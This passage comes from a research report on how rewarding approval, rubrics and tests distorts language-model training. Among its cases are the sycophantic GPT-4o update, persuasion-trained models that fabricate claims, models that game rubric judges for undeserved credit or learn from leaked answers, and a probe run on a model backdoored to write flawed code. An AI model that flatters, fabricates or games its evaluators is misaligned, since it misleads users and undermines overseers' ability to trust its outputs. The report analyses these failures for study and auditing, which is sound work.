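The second argument has some force, since raters do judge long texts that they haven't read. But a hurried rater can search a passage for a quotation, as the freelancers in this study could. The argument also doesn't explain why the model should argue about a story it hasn't seen. A model in that position may bluff whatever the raters reward, as a student would when writing about an unread book.

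The critics' results don't affect the evaluators' verdicts, so people did accept more wrong answers from these trained models. The reading experiment shows that approval can reward bluffing when neither the model nor the reward model can find out the truth, which is a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests. The programming experiment is better evidence for the general claim, because most of the problem descriptions were complete and the reward had a weak but real connection to correctness. But even in that experiment, the reward was a rule based on evaluators' habits, and the training didn't use any person's approval.

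### Hearts and changed minds

Meta has trained a model on the reactions of its chatbot's users, who can mark a reply with a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict these hearts and combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then randomly assigned users to one of three versions of the model, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

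| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model learned to say goodbye even when users weren't leaving. This habit is noticeable but probably accounts for little of the gain in hearts. If a goodbye still doubled the chance of a heart, the extra goodbyes would have raised the total number of hearts by only about 2 per cent. Most of the rest of the gain probably came from the model's more cheerful tone. Han and colleagues had made sure that the reward model had little preference for length, and replies stayed about as long as before, but the model evidently learned other shortcuts.

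Other researchers have rewarded models for changing people's minds, which, like winning approval, doesn't always require accuracy. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with language models. They trained a reward model to predict changes of opinion and used it to choose each reply from at least 12 candidates. With two open Llama models, this increased the average change of opinion by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

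The falsehoods seem to have been a side effect. Choosing replies this way also led the models to make more factual claims, which persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but wasn't significantly more persuasive. A reward can therefore make a model less truthful even if people don't respond to the falsehoods themselves.

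The researchers also fine-tuned the Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. The share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 percentage points, but persuasion didn't measurably increase. One possible reason is that some of the conversations succeeded mainly because the participant was easy to persuade, so copying the model's messages from them would achieve little.

The reward model in those experiments only chose among finished replies, whereas *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes training models with reinforcement learning to change the beliefs of simulated listeners. After 100 training steps with a stubborn listener, the number of fabricated claims per conversation rose from about one to more than six. The models used false information at a rate of 0.73 with a neutral listener and almost 1 with the stubborn one. A strict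 reviewer who can't check a model's claims may likewise teach it to be more convincing instead of more accurate. Real people might catch more of the fabricated claims than a simulated listener does.

Models that reason before they answer have the same weakness. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) added a false reward for using the word "absolutely". Reasoning models began to exploit it sooner than non-reasoning models, but both eventually did so almost all the time. With an ordinary reward model, the reasoning version of Llama 3.1 used fewer bullet lists than the non-reasoning version, but subtler tricks such as engagement bait increased.

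### Satisfying a criterion and pursuing approval

A model satisfies a criterion if its outputs have the features the criterion rewards, whatever the reason. It pursues approval if it represents what an evaluator will approve of and chooses its outputs on that basis. For example, a model that has learned to list five party ideas satisfies the reviewer's criterion. A model that pursued approval would list three for a reviewer who preferred three, even if the user had asked for five.

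Whether a model is following a habit or pursuing approval matters when a developer tries to fix the problem, much as it does with sincere and strategic contributors. New data that rewards three good ideas should correct a model that writes five out of habit, but a model that pursues approval might write three only when it expects someone to check.

Habit is enough to explain most of these results. Meta's model kept saying goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish, even though this was unlikely to win the user's approval. Wen and colleagues suggest that their programming model may have learned to predict evaluators' tests, but a program that passes two easy tests will often pass other easy tests without the model having predicted them.

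Examining models' internal activity hasn't settled whether training on human approval leads them to pursue approval. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that reads this activity. It worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code in response to a hidden trigger, but it did little better than chance at detecting wrong programs from Wen and colleagues' own programming model. That model may have had no internal sign of misleading anyone, or the probe may have looked for the wrong one. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) treats an internalised stand-in for the intended reward as a learned precursor to exploiting it. Researchers have deliberately trained a model to exploit reward models' biases, which shows that such pursuit is possible but not that ordinary training produces it.

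A behavioural test would have to change the evaluator and keep the task the same. Researchers could train a model with several named reviewers who have different tastes, then describe a new reviewer only in background documents. If the model adapted to the new reviewer's taste, even against the user's instructions, habit would be a poor explanation. Telling the model what the reviewer likes wouldn't be enough, because a model that only follows instructions would also adapt.

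## Rubrics and tests that write the criteria down

When a rater picks the better of two answers, the developer has to work out why. In 2025 and 2026, developers increasingly wrote scoring criteria in advance for a program or another AI model to apply. In mathematics and coding, a program can check the final answer or run tests. For open questions, such as requests for medical advice, a language model called a judge marks each answer against a rubric, which is a list of criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes them as a way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks with no automatic check. Rubrics can also supplement an automatic check by scoring the reasoning behind an answer.

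Experts write some of these criteria. HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, has 5,000 medical conversations and about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians. The clinicians decide what a good reply to each conversation should contain, so the judge only has to check whether a given reply contains it.

### Marking an answer about bicarbonate

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned rubrics into a training reward. Each criterion j has a weight w_j, and the judge sets c_j to 1 if the answer meets the criterion and to 0 if it doesn't. The reward is the share of the available points that the answer earns:

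r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j.

One of their questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents for a full correction. The reference answer is to give only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly can do harm.

The table applies their rubric, with the weights they used in training, to two invented answers. The short answer recommends 150 and explains why. The long answer works through the formula, quotes the patient's blood values, recommends the full 780, and adds that rapid correction has risks.

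| Criterion (shortened) | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Shows the steps to 780, then the lower dose | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Interprets the blood test's "base deficit" | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
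| Doesn't give the full dose without mentioning the risks | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Total | 5.3 | 2.6 (49%) | 2.9 (55%) |

The long answer recommends five times the safe dose and still scores higher. If the judge overlooks the missing lower dose and also gives the answer credit for the steps, its score rises to 68 per cent. During training, the model writes 16 answers to each question, and the algorithm makes the ones with above-average scores more likely. If all 16 were of these two kinds, the dangerous kind would become more common. If the model wrote an answer that met every criterion, that answer would score higher than both.

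Anyone who reads this rubric can find the fault and fix it, for example by giving zero to any answer with an unsafe dose. With preference data, someone would first have to infer from thousands of choices that raters were overlooking doses. But a rubric's author can only guard against mistakes they foresee. An answer that invents a drug interaction could still meet all seven criteria and get full marks.

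### Results of training on rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues also gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single mark out of ten. This worked better than adding up points, perhaps because a judge who sees the whole answer can mark it down heavily for one serious mistake. On HealthBench, the resulting model scored up to 31 per cent higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on a judge's marks without a rubric.

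In another experiment, they trained models on some of HealthBench's conversations and tested them on 1,000 others. The model trained with the clinicians' rubrics scored 34.8 per cent. One trained with rubrics that a language model had written from reference answers scored 35.9 per cent, but one trained with rubrics written without those answers scored only 32.0 per cent. Expert knowledge therefore seems to help, but experts may be able to supply it by writing a good answer instead of a list of criteria.

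These scores may overstate the improvement, because the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, was the judge in both training and testing. A model that had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes would also have scored well on the test. In a related test, removing the criteria that describe pitfalls made no difference to the score. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that language models struggle to write useful pitfall criteria, because doing so requires anticipating the mistakes another model will make.

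Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, compared rubrics with a simpler filter. They had a model write 32 answers to each question about a diagram, chart or other image, then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. One version chose the pairs by outcome-based filtering, which relies on a coarse signal such as whether the final answer is right. The other used rubrics that separated essential criteria from additional ones. Under the rubrics, the better answer in each pair had to meet nearly all the essential criteria, and the worse one had to fail at least one or fall partly short on two.

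Outcome-based filtering lowered the model's average score on three tests from 81.1 to 75.8, while rubric-based filtering raised it slightly, to 82.7. Scores on all three tests fell with the outcome filter and rose with the rubric filter. A model can misread a chart and still guess the right answer, so an outcome filter may reward the misreading, while a rubric that lists the chart's values would catch it. Yu and colleagues didn't test this explanation, though, and a five-point fall is surprisingly large for a filter that favours correct answers. Language models wrote these rubrics too, using human answers where the researchers trusted those answers.

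### Higher scores for worse answers

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that shares three authors with *Rubrics as Rewards*, studied how models exploit rubrics. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or a stronger model as the judge. A panel of three leading models from different companies then marked the same answers against the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria for which the model had newly earned credit and calculated what share, by weight, all three panel models judged unmet.

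| Judge during training | Undeserved new credit, medical | Undeserved new credit, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

If the panel were just stricter than GPT-4o-mini, that could explain why the share was high, but not why it rose. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) makes a similar point, that a fixed bias in either judge can't cause the two judges' scores to diverge during training. A third of the undeserved credit went to answers that met only one of a criterion's two requirements. The bicarbonate criterion, for example, asks for both the steps and the lower dose. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists flattery, self-praise and padding among the ways models exploit judges.

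HealthBench provided a further check on the medical models. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge reached its highest HealthBench score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, even though GPT-4o-mini kept giving it higher marks. The model trained with the stronger judge was still improving on HealthBench when training ended.

Using a stronger judge did not make up for what the rubrics left out. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the answers of the medical model trained under the stronger judge to those of the original model on 85.8 per cent of prompts, but without the rubrics it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 per cent. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were 1.1 points more complete, but 0.9 points less accurate, 1.1 less relevant and 2.9 less concise.

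Mahmoud and colleagues think the balance of criteria in the rubrics explains this. About 90 per cent of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and less than 9 per cent depended on whether the answer was correct or left something out. The trained model wrote much longer answers with more factual claims, including more false ones. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't retrain the model with a different balance, and they trained only one model in each condition.

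The panel's overall preferences may also differ from a physician's. The researchers compared the panel with human experts on individual criteria, and people might mind the extra length less than these models did. The increase in false claims is harder to dismiss as a matter of taste. HealthBench offers limited reassurance about the stronger judge, because 76 per cent of its weight rewards answers for including something, so longer answers can earn more points there too.

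### Tests that reject working code

Criteria should be easiest to write down in software, where a test is a program that a change either passes or fails. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, has 500 tasks based on issues reported and fixed in open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and its change must pass tests that it can't see. Many of these tests came with the original fix. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that such tests can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change, not every possible solution.

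When OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, it tried to remove bad tests by having three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported a new audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 per cent of them.

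In 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned, so a working fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features missing from the description. One task's tests covered three faults that the original programmer had fixed together, though its description mentioned only one of them.

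The audited tasks were among the hardest, so 59.4 per cent isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark. It is 82 faulty tasks, about 16 per cent of the 500, and the 362 unaudited tasks may contain more. Each task had three reviewers, yet at least 82 faulty ones got through, which shows how hard it is to spot a bad criterion before anyone has tried to meet it.

Some models passed these tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one it recalled a parameter from the project's public release notes in its reasoning. A test that requires an unstated name favours models that were trained on the answer. Developers also use similar tests as training rewards. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) reports that on hard problems, leading models often look for the answer instead of working it out, and attributes this to training tasks that leaked the answer.

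### Would a maintainer accept it?

Tests can also accept code that a project's maintainers would reject. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR had four maintainers from three projects in the SWE-bench benchmark review 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed code changes) without telling them who wrote each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written pull requests that the projects had accepted years earlier, and would have accepted only 68 per cent of them.

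After adjusting for that baseline, METR found that the models' success rates were on average 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' standard than by the tests. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the reported problem. Unlike human contributors, the models had no chance to respond to the reviews. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better.

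METR's maintainers also reviewed changes that had failed the tests and found that the tests had rejected valid changes in only one of 27 tasks. OpenAI's figure is probably so much higher because OpenAI audited tasks that a model kept failing, and these are more likely to have faulty tests. The maintainers rejected a third of the human changes, so their own standard evidently varies between people or has changed over time.

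The coding company Cognition tried to write that standard down. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark with tasks and criteria from more than 20 open-source developers, who each spent over 40 hours per task. Some criteria are blockers, which a maintainer would insist on, and a change that fails any of them scores zero. The other criteria add weighted points for qualities such as readability. If a blocker had required the safe dose, the long bicarbonate answer would have scored zero.

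The benchmark also tries to avoid the faults of older tests. A language model adapts the tests to the names a solution uses, so a working fix doesn't fail because of naming. Before a task is released, its author tries to pass it with a deliberately bad solution to find criteria that are too weak, then writes an unusual but valid solution to find any that are too rigid.

Some blockers are still debatable. One task asks for a new function that prints all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The user would see the same text either way, but the change scored zero because the lines could end up in different places if someone later altered the function. A careful maintainer might well insist that every line go through the function, while another might accept the change and tidy it up later. A model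 trained on the criterion would learn the stricter view.

Scores fell sharply when Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) added larger tasks and 43 per cent more blockers and put more emphasis on thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs even if the request mentions only one place.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
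| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% |

Cognition's own model, SWE-2, fell from third place to sixth among the eight models compared, but the benefit of Cognition's training carried over to the stricter test. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) explains that the company built SWE-2 by training Kimi K3 further. SWE-2 beat Kimi K3 by 5.8 points under the old criteria and by 6.2 under the new ones. This is some evidence against the suspicion that Cognition had fitted the model to the older criteria, which might arise from the fall in rank and from the statement in *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) that the company was applying the principles behind FrontierCode in training as well.

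Cognition keeps FrontierCode's tasks private so that models can't learn the answers. This also prevents outsiders from auditing the criteria as OpenAI's engineers audited SWE-bench Verified. If Cognition published the tasks, other maintainers could challenge a doubtful blocker, but developers could also train models on them, deliberately or by accident.

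## Evidence from deployed models

Outsiders rarely know how a company trained a released model, so they rely on the developer's account or compare outputs. The most detailed account concerns an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT in April 2025 and withdrew within days.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

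OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, gives more detail. The GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including fresher data, changes involving the model's memory of its users, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But someone who asks whether to quit their job may give an encouraging reply a thumbs-up long before finding out whether the advice was good.

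OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 0.4 higher than a flattering one, and each of two changes shifts the difference by 0.25 toward flattery. With either change alone, the honest reply still leads by 0.15, but with both, the flattering reply leads by 0.1. Testing each change separately would miss this, so it has to be caught when the combined model is evaluated.

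The combined model did well in most of OpenAI's behaviour tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. The user trial was also a poor check on the new reward, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model that has learned to get thumbs-up ratings should do well on that measure even if its advice is no better.

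Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but they didn't explicitly identify sycophancy. The company weighed these impressions against favourable numbers and released the update because the trial users had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI is much surer of what it did than of why the model changed:

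| Claim | OpenAI's confidence |
|---|---|
| The update added a reward based on users' ratings | Stated as fact |
| The behaviour tests and user trial looked good | Stated as fact |
| The changes together weakened the main reward signal | "We believe" |
| Each change contributed to the sycophancy | "May have", in an early assessment |
| User feedback amplified the shift | "Likely" |
| Memory makes sycophancy worse | Seen in some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect |

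Neither account describes an experiment in which OpenAI retrained the model without the new reward, which would have shown how much the reward affected the model's behavior. Restoring the old version doesn't identify the cause either, because it reversed every change at once. Shapira and colleagues find the same weakness in research on sycophancy after RLHF, which they call mostly observational. OpenAI's explanation is still credible, since the company has the training records and had little to gain from blaming its own choice of reward.

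OpenAI said it would now block a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if user trials went well. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction as well. That would still reward approval, but users would have had time to notice bad advice.

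### Llama 4 on LMArena

Earlier that month, Meta had released Llama 4 Maverick. Meta's launch announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), reported a score of 1417, based on visitors' votes on LMArena. But the score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that differed from the model people could download.

An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 ranked second on LMArena, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). In the more than 2,000 comparisons LMArena published, the model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. It fell to fifth when LMArena applied style control, which statistically adjusts for features such as length and formatting. The released version later ranked 32nd.

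Length and formatting therefore seem to explain only a small part of the difference. The experimental version may also have been friendlier in ways that the adjustment doesn't account for, or it may have given better answers. The ranks also exaggerate the difference, because many models had nearly the same score.

Meta said it was experimenting with many versions and had optimised this one for chat. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena replied that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and said it was updating its policies. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate accusation that the company had trained on test questions.

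Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. But he may not have known the details first-hand. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that LeCun has also said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama.

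These statements don't explain how Meta made the experimental version. It could have trained a model on people's votes, or made many versions and picked the one voters liked best.

### Private tests of many versions

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta tested 27 private versions on LMArena before releasing Llama 4, and that Google tested ten in the first three months of 2025. A developer could test several versions, publish the best score and keep the others secret. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with these companies on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses.

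Part of the advantage is luck, because each score is an estimate from a limited number of votes and the highest of several scores is probably too high. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about 21 points. If 27 identical models had 95 per cent margins of that size, the best score would be about 21 points too high on average.

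Arena, which runs LMArena, replied correctly that the two copies' scores were within the margin of error, but a developer who can pick the higher score benefits from that error. Arena argued more convincingly that the error shrinks as new votes arrive. It estimated that the advantage is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes and falls to zero as votes accumulate. Arena also objected to Singh and colleagues' simulated gain of about 100 points, which depended on a spread of scores that the researchers had chosen. They give that figure for ten versions in one passage but about 50 points for 20 versions in another, so neither is a reliable estimate of the real advantage.

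Two versions of a larger Cohere model, both strong candidates in the company's internal tests, scored 1059 and 1097 on LMArena, though their margins of error overlapped slightly. If voters really do prefer the higher-scoring version, it will keep its lead as new votes come in. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. But the version voters like best may just have more of the formatting they favour and fewer of the refusals they dislike. Choosing among 27 versions is best-of-N sampling with whole models instead of answers, and it favours any trait that tends to accompany a high score.

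Singh and colleagues also fine-tuned models with different shares of LMArena data. As the share rose from zero to 70 per cent, the win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses an AI judge. The experiment therefore shows that models can adapt to LMArena's kind of prompt, but not that people would prefer their answers.

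Arena also said that its rules for private testing had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test models privately. In an earlier reply quoted by Willison, LMArena said it published a score only for the model a developer released. The Llama 4 score had been an exception. Willison objected that the reply ignored the incentive to test dozens of models and keep the best. If a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, Arena now planned to label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

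### Overused words

LMArena voters reward formatting, which they can see, but raters may also favour certain words without noticing. Some researchers suspect this is why chatbots overuse words such as "delve". *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) identified 21 words that ChatGPT overused and that had become much more common in biomedical abstracts since 2020 for no obvious reason. "Delves" had risen from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words.

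These words were much rarer in research abstracts, news and Wikipedia than in ChatGPT's abstracts, so the model probably wasn't just reproducing the frequencies in its training text. Another theory is that "delve" comes from the English of raters in countries such as Nigeria. Juzek and Ward found no support for this in a collection of national varieties of English, but the collection has only about a million words for most varieties. Even if "delves" were five times as common in Nigerian English as in the 2020 abstracts, it would appear about once in a sample of that size, so the test could rule out only a very large difference.

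The researchers also asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the overused words. Participants tended to reject abstracts that had "delve" in the first sentence but otherwise showed no clear preference. The researchers called the result inconclusive, partly because making ChatGPT include the words may have produced worse abstracts.

*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compared a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 from before training on human feedback with one from after it. Both versions continued the same 9,853 abstracts. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the earlier version's text and 51.4 times in the later version's. Meta had also given the later version other training, such as practice in following instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback.

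The researchers then had the later version write many abstracts from the same notes. They paired abstracts containing many of the words it used unusually often with abstracts of about the same length containing few. They recruited 400 people, 90 per cent of them in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia, to resemble the workforce that AI companies often use. Across 4,039 ratings, participants chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4 per cent of the time, a preference unlikely to be due to chance.

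The preference is small, though, corresponding to a reward lead of about 0.1 in the Bradley-Terry model. Even under the strong optimisation of the earlier sycophancy example, where β was 10, that lead would multiply the odds of the preferred version by only 2.6, whereas "nuanced" became more than 80 times as common. In pairs where only one abstract contained "nuanced", participants chose that abstract just 46.6 per cent of the time. If human feedback is the cause, either the original raters had stronger preferences or training magnified weak ones, as reward models have done with length.

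The original raters may well have judged differently from the participants in 2025, who may already have recognised "nuanced" as a sign of AI writing. Juzek and Ward also suspect that hurried raters treat such words as evidence of quality. If they're right, they excluded the people most likely to show this effect, because they removed nearly half of their participants, mostly for failing attention checks.

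Raters' age is another possible explanation, since most of these words were becoming more common before ChatGPT, and younger people may like them. Other evidence suggests that feedback can't explain everything about AI style. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) reports that all 13 models it tested overused "However" at the start of sentences, including Pythia-410m, a small model not trained on human feedback. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) attributes models' overuse of emphatic self-correction to both marketing copy and RLHF, but notes that its measurements can't establish the cause.

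### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI has traced one overused word, "goblin", much further than outsiders could. Its *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company later found that the "Nerdy" personality, an optional style for ChatGPT, accounted for 2.5 per cent of replies but 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions. Nerdy replies therefore mentioned goblins at about 78 times the rate of other ChatGPT replies.

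OpenAI then compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs that mentioned the creatures higher. This comparison directly measures the link between a trait and a reward. OpenAI did not publish such a measurement for the GPT-4o update.

The habit of mentioning goblins also spread beyond the Nerdy personality. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them. OpenAI thinks reusing the model's outputs as fine-tuning data can reinforce such habits, and it found many mentions of goblins in the data for GPT-5.5. It removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training, and goblins appeared even more often in its outputs than in GPT-5.4's.

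The report names the reward as the cause but doesn't say whether human ratings had shaped it, so it isn't evidence that raters liked goblins. As of December 2026, no system card or incident report from that year appears to attribute a fault in a model to approval by raters or users.

The GPT-4o update remains the best evidence that rewarding approval can cause problems in a released model, but how much the ratings contributed is still unknown. To measure that, outsiders would need two versions of the model that differed only in the disputed reward, or at least the scores each reward gave to the same outputs. Developers have or can produce this information, but they rarely publish it.

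## Methods for auditing drift caused by reviewers

A developer with access to its own records can look for drift in the review process, the raters' choices, the reward model and the trained model. It needs to check more than one of these. For example, review records may show that reviewers have come to favour long answers, but the developer would have to examine the chatbot's answers to see whether it has become wordier, and those answers alone would not show the cause.

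### Keeping what reviewers reject

A developer can't tell from accepted items alone whether reviewers or contributors have changed. Suppose half of all submitted answers are long, and reviewers accept 62 per cent of long and short answers alike. If they start accepting 71 per cent of the long ones, long answers will make up 53 per cent of the accepted data. That share would be the same if reviewers hadn't changed but contributors had started writing long answers 53 per cent of the time. A developer who also keeps the rejected items can tell the two cases apart by comparing the acceptance rates for long and short answers.

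A useful rejection log contains every version of an item, the reviewer, the date, the guideline in force at the time and the reason for the decision. It needs every version because contributors often correct rejected work and resubmit it, and the corrected version may overwrite the rejected one. The recorded reasons can reveal a new standard early, although a reviewer who prefers long answers may write "unclear" on a short one. The log also misses answers that contributors never submitted because they expected a rejection.

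If reviewers start accepting more long answers, an auditor can't tell from even a complete log whether the reviewers have come to like length or contributors now write better long answers. To find out, someone has to judge old and new answers by the same standard.

### Blind re-review

In a blind re-review, a second group judges a sample of items without knowing who wrote them, when, or what the first reviewer decided. If current reviewers accept more of last year's long submissions than last year's reviewers did, the criterion has changed. If they accept last year's submissions at the same rate as last year's reviewers did but accept more of this year's, the submissions have probably changed.

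The sample must include rejected items. Take the earlier example in which reviewers accept 90 per cent of polished drafts and 30 per cent of plain ones, or 60 per cent overall. If equally strict reviewers judge only the accepted drafts again, they will accept just 75 per cent of them, because some plain drafts passed by chance the first time. A manager could easily mistake this for a stricter standard. The same reviewers would accept 37.5 per cent of the rejected drafts, so a sample with accepted and rejected drafts in their original proportions would give the original 60 per cent. METR found that maintainers would accept only 68 per cent of human-written code changes that their projects had accepted years earlier. Because all those changes had passed once, some of the shortfall would have appeared even if nobody's standard had changed.

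The choice of second reviewers limits what a re-review can find. Colleagues who trained on the same guideline and work to the same deadline will probably make the same mistakes as the first reviewers. Subject experts with more time are more likely to notice that a polished answer is wrong, but they may also care about things the developer doesn't.

Developers can also compare reviewers by giving them the same items, since a reviewer's acceptance rate may be higher only because their work was easier. Suppose two reviewers judge the same 100 items, and the first accepts 15 that the second rejects, while the second accepts five that the first rejects. The first reviewer is probably more lenient, and the 15 items may show what that reviewer overlooks. Developers can't tell from this comparison which reviewer is right, and they can't detect a change that affects both equally.

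### Anchor items and sample size

Anchor items are items of known quality that a developer uses to measure changes in reviewers' standards. The developer mixes them into the ordinary work at regular intervals and records how many pass. Because the items stay the same, a change in contributors can't affect the result.

Suppose acceptance of long anchor items rises from 62 to 71 per cent between two independent samples of n items each. The usual test divides the difference by its standard error:

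z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(2p̄(1 − p̄)/n),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two acceptance rates and p̄ is their average, here 0.665. With 200 items in each sample, z is about 1.9, just below the conventional threshold of 1.96, which chance alone exceeds about one time in 20. With 400 items in each, z is about 2.7, and chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

The smaller sample doesn't show that reviewers' standards are stable, because samples of 200 will miss a true nine-point change slightly more than half the time. Samples of 400 will still miss it about a quarter of the time.

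These figures assume that every judgement is independent, but judgements by the same person tend to be alike. A standard correction, the Kish design effect, divides the sample size by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of judgements per reviewer and ρ is the correlation between them. If 20 reviewers judge 20 anchors each and ρ is only 0.05, their 400 judgements are worth about 205 independent ones. If a different 20 reviewers produce the second sample, z falls back to 1.9. Using the same reviewers both times avoids most of this problem, because each reviewer's usual leniency cancels out.

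Using the same anchors in both rounds also makes drift easier to detect. Suppose reviewers judge 200 anchors twice, and 26 change from rejected to accepted while 8 change the other way. The acceptance rate again rises by nine points, but z is now 18/√34, or about 3.1. However, reviewers may recognise the items and repeat their earlier decisions, which would hide a real change.

The developer also needs short anchors of similar quality. If acceptance of these also rises by nine points, reviewers have become more lenient in general and haven't started to prefer longer items. Anchors reveal changes only in the features they contain. Their "known" quality also rests on somebody's earlier judgement, so if that person overvalued length too, the anchors would preserve the mistake.

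### Raters under strain

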